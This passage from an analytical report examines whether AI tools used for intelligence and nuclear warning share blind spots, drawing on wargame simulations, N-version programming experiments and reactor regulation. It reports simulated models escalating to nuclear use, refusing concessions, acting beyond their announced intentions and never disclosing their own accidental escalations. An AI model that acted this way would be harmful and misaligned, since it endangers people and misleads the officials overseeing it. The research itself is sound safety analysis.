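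The formula gives the accuracy of an average, not the chance that all the models are wrong together. If two models are each wrong 30% of the time, a correlation of 0.68 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 78% of the time. At a correlation of 0.40, it is 58%. Both correlations come from questions about misconceptions, which models may get wrong because the same mistakes appear throughout their training text. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that this could raise the correlations. None of the questions were about future events.

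The preference optimisation mentioned in the title is the part of post-training that teaches a model to favour highly rated answers. In the Tulu 3 family of models, this stage raised the correlation between copies of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a much larger one. The training therefore made each model agree more with its own copies, but these results don't show whether it made different developers' models more alike, which would matter more to a government that had bought models from two developers.

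### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

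The games covered seven crises, including a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and the fear of a first strike. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a number for scoring, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only written descriptions.

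Payne also added accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more severe one. The simulation informed the model of the accident but showed its opponent only the action.

All three models were aggressive. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Threatening or using nuclear weapons led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn in only a quarter of 268 cases.

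The models differed more in how they predicted their opponents and how they responded to deadlines.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting the opponent | 43 points too low | 6 points too high | 55 points too high |
| Average action without a deadline | 78 | 187 | 183 |
| Average action with a deadline | 200 | 198 | 180 |
| Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | 64% | 86% | 79% |
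| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 2, both by accident | 0 | 1, by choice |

The share of games with tactical nuclear use includes cases in which an accident pushed a model over the line.

### Errors in opposite directions

The first row of the table is the most relevant to warning, because predicting a rival's next move is close to an analyst's job. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint and Gemini too much aggression. A government relying on GPT-5.2 would have been more prone to miss attacks, and one relying on Gemini would have been more prone to false alarms. This is evidence against the idea that all leading models misjudge a rival in the same direction.

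The comparison is not entirely fair, because the models were predicting different opponents. Apart from one game against its own copy, GPT-5.2 predicted only Claude and Gemini, while Gemini predicted only Claude and GPT-5.2. Differences in how the opponents behaved could therefore explain some of a model's apparent optimism or pessimism. A better test would give all three models the same record of a crisis and ask each to predict the next move.

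Claude and Gemini did make one mistake in common, which was to underestimate how sharply GPT-5.2 would escalate when it faced defeat at a deadline. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had been restrained and had often failed to carry out its threats. On the second-last turn of one game, Claude was ahead, judged that GPT-5.2 might be losing its resolve, and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities, and won. On the final turn of another game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

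In a different game, Gemini had noted that repeated bluffing might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only a threat. Models from two developers had misjudged the same opponent in the same direction, much as two intelligence offices might miss an attack after months of false alarms. But these are a few striking examples from a small number of games, and any forecaster, human or AI, who relied on an opponent's past behaviour could make the same mistake.

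The 46 accidents, spread over 18 games, may be another case of shared misreading. According to Payne, the models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate, and no model ever told its opponent that one of its own escalations had been unintended. If real tools did the same, either side's tools could mistake the other's accidental launch or unauthorised alert for an attack.

Treating an unexpected escalation as deliberate was often reasonable, though, because Claude regularly and intentionally went further than it had announced once a crisis reached the nuclear level. Payne's evidence that models mistook accidents for deliberate moves consists of examples of their reasoning, not a count of how often they considered an accident and wrongly dismissed it.

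The first-strike scenario most resembled a warning problem. In its briefing, the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack, perhaps within hours, and failure to act first meant certain destruction. Gemini treated this as true and launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn of one game. Claude began cautiously, citing significant gaps and only moderate confidence in its intelligence. GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in early rounds when no deadline was enforced but became much more aggressive when one was.

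The three models responded differently to the warning, although only a few games used this scenario. It is also hard to call Gemini's response a misreading, because the briefing presented the threat as credible and waiting as fatal. A model could follow the briefing faithfully and still start a nuclear war.

### Older models and the effect of the rules

Earlier tests found a similar mix of shared aggression and large differences between models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight countries over 14 days, using the same model for all eight in each simulation. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and behave safely. Each model ran ten times in each of three scenarios, one of which began without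 any conflict.

All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. But in the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score was 20.9, compared with 9.8 for GPT-4, 4.8 for Claude 2 and 4.4 for Llama-2-Chat. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so occasionally. About 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear. The three GPT models behaved very differently even though they came from one developer, and the later stages of training seem to account for much of the difference.

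Part of the apparent escalation comes from the scoring. A show of military force added four points and a peaceful gesture subtracted only two, so a country that did one of each still counted as escalating. GPT-3.5 also wrote the daily summary of events in every simulation, whichever model was playing. Rivera and colleagues did not expect the choice of summariser to have much effect, but all the players depended on the same model's account of events.

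*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used short questions instead of extended games. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and Scale AI ran the project together. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers swapped different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions. They put these to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2 72B.

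Qwen2, Gemini and the smaller Llama recommended significantly more escalation than Claude and GPT-4o did. All seven models treated some countries differently from others, often recommending less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Models from American, European and Chinese developers shared this bias. If the models also expected countries to behave as they recommended, American and Chinese analysts could both get predictions that overstated American aggression or understated Chinese aggression. But the benchmark measures preferences rather than predictions, and Jensen and colleagues stress that its questions have no objectively correct answers, so it cannot show that any model misread a situation.

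Shared preferences could still be dangerous, because the chain of matching alerts described earlier requires only that both models favour escalation, even if they interpret the evidence differently.

It is uncertain how much of that preference would persist outside a game. In Payne's simulation, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and gaining enough territory won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but conceding gave up territory and earned no reward for keeping the peace. The briefings also warned that backing down would look weak or invite further challenges. Three models might all refuse to make concessions simply because they understood these incentives.

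Payne responds to the objection that the Cold War setting steered the models by noting that they behaved very differently with the same setting and briefings. This is a good argument that the setting did not determine everything they did, but features common to every game could still have caused the behaviour common to every model. The results with and without deadlines suggest that such features matter. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action was less than half as severe as the other models', but with one, all three averages were between 180 and 200. However, the deadline games also used different crises, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

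A model's answers also depend on its prompt. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a prompt without changing its meaning led models to recommend different actions in a wargame. In the prediction-market experiments, giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44. Two governments that used the same model with different instructions might therefore get less similar advice than these simulations suggest, while similar instructions might make the advice from different models more alike than governments expect.

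### Comparison with people

Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames have tended to be more cautious than the models they tested. They suggest the models may have learned from academic writing that concentrates on how conflicts escalate, but they did not test this.

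People were also better forecasters in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. The study used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084, and the best model, Claude, scored 0.161. Part of the crowd's advantage probably came from combining many forecasts and updating them as news arrived, whereas each model answered once from a short description.

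People were more accurate than the models, but their errors were not independent of the models' errors. The study sorted some of the questions into five subjects and compared the average human and model errors in each. For questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch, these averages had a correlation of 0.87. On geopolitical questions, people overestimated the chance of events by about 7 percentage points, almost exactly as much as the models. The models may have picked up this tendency from the news and commentary that people read.

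With only five subjects, the correlation could easily be a coincidence. For questions resolved after the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but that figure is based on even fewer questions. The change between the two periods was not statistically significant.

Payne compares the models' treatment of accidents in the simulated crises to a well-known human bias, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character or intentions rather than their circumstances. GPT-5.2's prediction that its opponents would show restraint resembles the wishful thinking that historians have found among leaders before wars. If the models learned these biases from people, a human reviewer may be less likely to catch them.

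## Whether using different models restores independence

A government that worries about shared blind spots can buy its second tool from another company. Software engineers had the same idea in the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs to the same specification, the programs all run on the same data, and the system takes the majority answer. The best-known test of the method used a missile-defence program, and in 2026 researchers repeated it with AI models as the programmers.

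### Twenty-seven programmers and one interceptor

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system that checked simulated radar echoes against 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

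Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates that if the failures had been independent, they would have coincided on only about 127 cases.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared university did not explain the overlap. Even the student who knew most about this kind of software, having worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. One shared fault was in a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases.

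Defenders of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded only that the method might still work but could be less reliable than the independence calculation implied.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why working separately is not enough. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. If two programmers are a random choice from this population, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all the inputs, this gives

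P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, two programs would fail together at a rate equal to the squared average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes programs fail together more often than that. Suppose that 98% of inputs are trivial and that half of all programs fail on each of the other 2%. The average program then fails 1% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in 10,000 cases, but here they do so once in 200.

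As in the voting model described earlier, a majority vote does harm on inputs that most programmers get wrong.

The formula changes if the two programs come from different populations, A and B, that find different things hard:

P(both fail) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two θs

The covariance is large if both populations tend to fail on the same inputs, close to zero if their failures are unrelated, and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. A second supplier therefore helps a government only to the extent that its model tends to fail on different inputs from the first supplier's.

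### The same specification, written by AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 23 AI models in five coding tools: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each model tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random cases.

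The AI programs averaged 387 failures in a million cases, compared with about 700 for the students' programs, and 27 of the 48 AI programs never failed. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates, so the students may be an easy standard to beat.

Two or more of the AI programs failed together on 429 cases, 3.7 times the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The ratio for the students' programs was about ten. The AI programs' ratio understates how correlated their failures were, because one program failed 10,469 times and its chance overlaps with the others make up roughly three-quarters of the expected 115. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with 2.7 expected.

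Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The failures were concentrated in two of the 15 conditions, both of which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two can differ greatly if the points are nearly in a line. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several vendors' tools.

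Ron and colleagues then tested every group of three programs, taking the majority answer in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with AI is useful.

The same figures also support a less favourable reading. The 17,296 groups averaged 131 failures each, or about 2.27 million in total. Only 5,452 groups failed at all, so those groups averaged about 416 failures each, close to the worst group's 419. Most groups therefore never failed, and nearly all the rest failed about as often as an ordinary faulty program. Voting did not remove the shared fault. More than four-fifths of the drop in the average came from removing errors that only the worst program made.

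The totals fit if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases, because 5,406 of the possible groups of three include at least two of those 18. The other 46 failing groups could come from two programs that shared a much rarer fault. If so, a program chosen at random had a 37.5% chance of containing the main fault. A random group of three had a 31.3% chance of containing it in at least two programs, so adding two programs reduced the risk only slightly.

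None of the 11 accepted Codex programs failed, so in hindsight an office would have done better to use Codex for everything than to mix vendors. The office could not have learned this from the acceptance tests, because all 48 programs passed them. A fault that affects 419 cases in a million has only about an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random tests.

### How much voting gains

A single specification could be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming contest problems and 12 models, not including the largest frontier models. Among programs that passed basic tests, a single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time on average, compared with 91% for five programs voting together.

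To judge this gain, they compared it with what voting would have achieved if failures were independent:

share captured = actual gain from voting ÷ gain under independence

| Who wrote the programs | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination of models | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| One model wrote them all | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.69 |

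The independence figure assumes that every test of a program is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that even programmers with nothing in common would fall short of it, so a score below 1 does not reflect the models' similarity alone. The difference between 0.24 and 0.44 is a better guide to what using several models adds. That is a real benefit, and a well-chosen pair of models does better. Different prompts added almost nothing, so an office is unlikely to get a useful second opinion by giving the same model new instructions.

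No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems on which it passed the basic tests, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97%. A government could reasonably conclude that it should find the best model before paying for a combination.

Nogueira and colleagues also found in their programming study that the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weak ones, but in the exam-question studies described earlier, the more accurate models were more alike. The results may differ because the tasks do, or because the programming study left out the strongest models. But failures in the programming study overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, and a nuclear crisis is closer to an edge case than to a routine day.

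Programs that gave different answers sometimes used the same reasoning. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same basic mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Two intelligence tools could similarly give different counts of the missile launchers that had moved while both wrongly treated any movement as preparation for war.

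### What another model cannot supply

Better selection of models might reduce the overlap, but some shared errors occur because none of the models has the necessary information. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider a developer who produces several models from one set of training data, each accurate on its own. They analyse mathematically how often all the models are wrong about the same case.

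Some of these joint errors come from chance in the training process, so retraining on the same data with new random numbers may produce a model that gets the case right. If the training method is stable enough and usually right about the case, the chance that every model is wrong shrinks exponentially as the developer trains more of them.

Other joint errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose that one report in 1,000 describes an unusual kind of harmless exercise. A collection of m reports contains no example with probability

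(1 − 0.001)^m

For 1,000 reports, this is about 37%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4,600 reports, and to one in a million about 13,800. The probability does not depend on how many models are trained on the collection. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learning method avoids this need for more data. They conclude that, without independent sources of data, using several models gives false security on such cases. A government cannot simply collect ten times as many examples of nuclear crises.

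An intelligence service could split its archive of classified reports in two and train a model on each half, though each tool would lose some accuracy. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier theorem about this kind of split. Under certain conditions, it gives a better guarantee against both models being wrong together than the usual guarantee against error for one model trained on all the data.

However, tools that an agency fine-tunes on separate halves would still share a foundation model. Suppose half of all possible foundation models lead to tools that misread a certain event 20% of the time, and the other half lead to tools that never do. Three tools would all misread the event 0.1% of the time if their foundation models were chosen separately, and 0.4% of the time if they shared one. The theorems concern yes-or-no classification by idealised learners, so the exact rates may not apply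 to language models.

### Checks that use other evidence

Eckhardt and Lee's formula suggests looking for a check whose hard cases are largely unrelated to the model's. Radar is the clearest example, because a mistranslated intercept cannot change a radar reading. Keeping language models out of the path from the sensors to the duty officers would preserve this independence, though the officers would lose the speed of a single combined picture.

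Intelligence warning has no equivalent of radar as an independent check, so the best available substitute is a person who reads the original intercept or looks at the original photograph. Giving the same summary to a different model is a much weaker check, because an error in the summary would reach both models. But human readers are slow, and there are never enough good linguists. They also share some of the models' biases, as the forecasting results suggested, so their errors would not be completely independent.

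It probably matters whether analysts see the model's answer before forming their own view. In an invented example, suppose a tool misreads 2% of reports and an analyst working alone would misread 10% of those. Both would then be wrong on 0.2% of reports. If seeing the tool's answer first led the analyst to accept half of its errors, both would be wrong on 1%. The experiments on automation bias described earlier make such an increase plausible. An analyst who writes down a view before opening the tool's summary avoids this influence on that report, although earlier AI briefings may still have shaped what the analyst expects.

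Reading everything twice takes more staff time, and an office that has already cut staff because the software reads faster may not have anyone to do it. Analysts could limit the second reading to reports that would raise an alert, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample is important for catching missed attacks, since a report that the tool wrongly dismissed would not be in the first group.

Independent checks also produce more disagreements, and somebody must decide what to do about them. Some engineers can avoid this problem by making the system default to a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which used two separately written programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings. If the programs disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement turned the signals red.

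Nuclear warning has no safe default equivalent to a red signal. If one tool reports preparations for an attack and another does not, raising the alert may frighten a rival, and doing nothing may leave the country exposed. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the most critical systems have no safe state, which fits launch warning well. For intelligence warning, the closest to a safe state is a pause while a person rechecks the evidence. This works only if officials have agreed beforehand who that person is and how long the pause may last.

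### The reactor regulator's approach

Nuclear power regulators have had to decide how much diversity is enough. In 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy on digital safety systems. It required applicants to assume that a common software fault had disabled the reactor's protection system, and to show that the plant could still cope with each event in its safety analysis. Where it could not, the applicant had to provide a different means of protection and explain why the same fault was unlikely to disable that too. Operators also had to have displays and manual controls that did not depend on the protection system's computers.

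Applicants did not have to prove how likely a shared software fault was, which is very hard to do. In 2023 the commission let them make more use of risk estimates in deciding what protection was adequate. Its technical guidance covers several kinds of diversity, including differences in software, equipment, design teams and measured signals. By those standards, replacing one company's language model with another's changes the software and the design team, but the signals may stay the same.

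A defence ministry could do the same exercise. For each foundation model in use, officials would assume that every tool built on it was wrong in the same direction on the same day. They would work out what the leader would be told and which sensor, document or person could contradict it. If none could, they would have found a gap without knowing β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause.

The reactor precedent applies only partly to warning systems. A reactor can usually shut down safely, and an unnecessary shutdown costs money without alarming a nuclear-armed neighbour. Reactor owners also answer to an outside regulator that can refuse a licence. Military warning systems normally have no such regulator, so a ministry would be checking its own work unless it gave an independent office access to the classified details and the power to delay a purchase.

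### Records, joint tests and updates

For this exercise, officials need to know which tools share a model. A useful lineage record would list each tool's base model and version, the data used to fine-tune it, any known teacher models, and the documents or sensor feeds it reads. The Pentagon's search for Claude in its contractors' software shows how much work it takes to collect this information afterwards.

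Lineage records are much less useful for predicting errors. In the exam studies, having the same developer only slightly increased how often two models gave the same wrong answer. The records can help identify near-copies and which tools to inspect when one fails, but they are not enough to establish that the remaining tools are independent. Suppliers may also not know everything their models were trained on.

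A ministry could test for joint error more directly by giving its tools the same cases and counting how often they were all wrong. It could then choose the tools that work best together. Turkmen and colleagues chose models this way, adding one at a time according to which contributed the most new information about the right answer. On two sets of exam questions and a set of film reviews, their method consistently did better than picking the most accurate models, for the same number of queries. They also prove that picking the most accurate models is best if errors are independent, so the method's advantage comes entirely from the correlation between errors.

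Testing whether two models make errors independently is practical when the errors are fairly common. If two translation tools are each wrong 5% of the time, 2,000 test sentences will produce about 100 errors from each. If those errors were independent, both tools would be wrong on about five of the same sentences, so 40 or 50 would be an obvious excess. Intelligence services could start with their many old intercepts that already have reliable translations.

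Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. By the rule given earlier for testing a single model, a government would need about three million cases without a joint failure to show that two tools fail together less than once in a million, and no archive of crises has nearly that many. Finding that the tools rarely fail together on translation would also be weak evidence about whether they misjudge a rival's intentions together.

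Ordinary testing may miss shared faults. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch errors peculiar to one program but miss those common to several, which involve subtler misunderstandings. Testers should therefore include many unusual cases, such as an exercise held at an unexpected time of year. They also need to keep the cases secret, because a supplier that trained on them would spoil the test, and an adversary who obtained the results would have a list of ways to deceive every tool at once.

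Staggered updates, which Hammond and colleagues recommend, are cheaper. If a ministry updates half of its tools a few weeks before the rest, comparing the two halves may expose a new fault. But the delay leaves known faults, including security holes, in the older tools for longer. The comparison also won't expose errors that both versions share, which may be most of them if the update was small. An urgent security fix may have to go everywhere at once, but most improvements in writing style or speed can wait.

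These measures protect against different failures, and a ministry with limited money has to choose among them. For any report that could lead to an alert, the priority should be separate evidence and human readers who assess the report before seeing the model's answer. A second language model is worth adding where it costs little, particularly for translation, but officials should not treat its agreement with the first as independent confirmation until joint tests of the two models support doing so.

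### Telling a rival about a fault

A government can diversify its own tools, but it has little control over its rival's. Making the two sides' models different would not necessarily reduce the total danger either, because there would be fewer joint misreadings but more one-sided ones. Correcting a fault that both models share reduces both kinds of misreading.

Suppose American testers discover that a widely used open-weight model mistakes a certain kind of satellite failure for an attack. If Chinese tools use a related model, telling China about the fault would make the United States safer. Schelling made a similar argument for buying a distrusted partner a padlock. The United States would lose little by sharing the information once it had fixed its own tools.

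But a state also has reasons not to warn another about a fault in a model. The warning may reveal which model the sender uses or how it tests. The recipient could use the fault to deceive the sender's allies, or against any of the sender's own tools that still have it. The recipient might also suspect that the warning is a trick to make it ignore real evidence. And the sender gives away a fault that its own intelligence service might want to exploit.

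Publishing faults through the model's developer would avoid some of these problems. A developer can tell all its users about a fault at once, as software companies do with security holes, and neither government has to admit to using the model. This would work best for faults in public models. It would not help with faults that a military introduced through its own secret fine-tuning, because outsiders would be unlikely to find them.

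Washington and Beijing now have a possible route for more direct messages. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. In a statement on 26 September, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

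The channel could be useful once one side has recognised a mistake. If an AI tool led China to move missiles and Chinese officers then found the error, they could tell the Americans why the missiles had moved. The models in Payne's simulated crises never sent a message of this kind after an accident. But a government would have to admit an embarrassing failure quickly, and its rival would have to believe the explanation while the missiles were still out of their garrisons. Regular reports of minor incidents in calm periods might make a later report more credible.

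The channel would be less useful for a mistake that nobody has noticed. Officials who believe a wrong intelligence summary will think they are responding to a real threat, not an AI incident. If they use the channel to ask whether the other side sees the same threat, a rival with a similar model may confirm the error. They would do better to ask for something they can check, such as the date of an exercise or the return of the missiles to their garrison.

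A few hours of discussion could settle a misunderstanding about an exercise, but a launch warning leaves only minutes, and officials spend much of that time checking the sensors and finding the leader. The channel also leaves out Russia, where the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 occurred.
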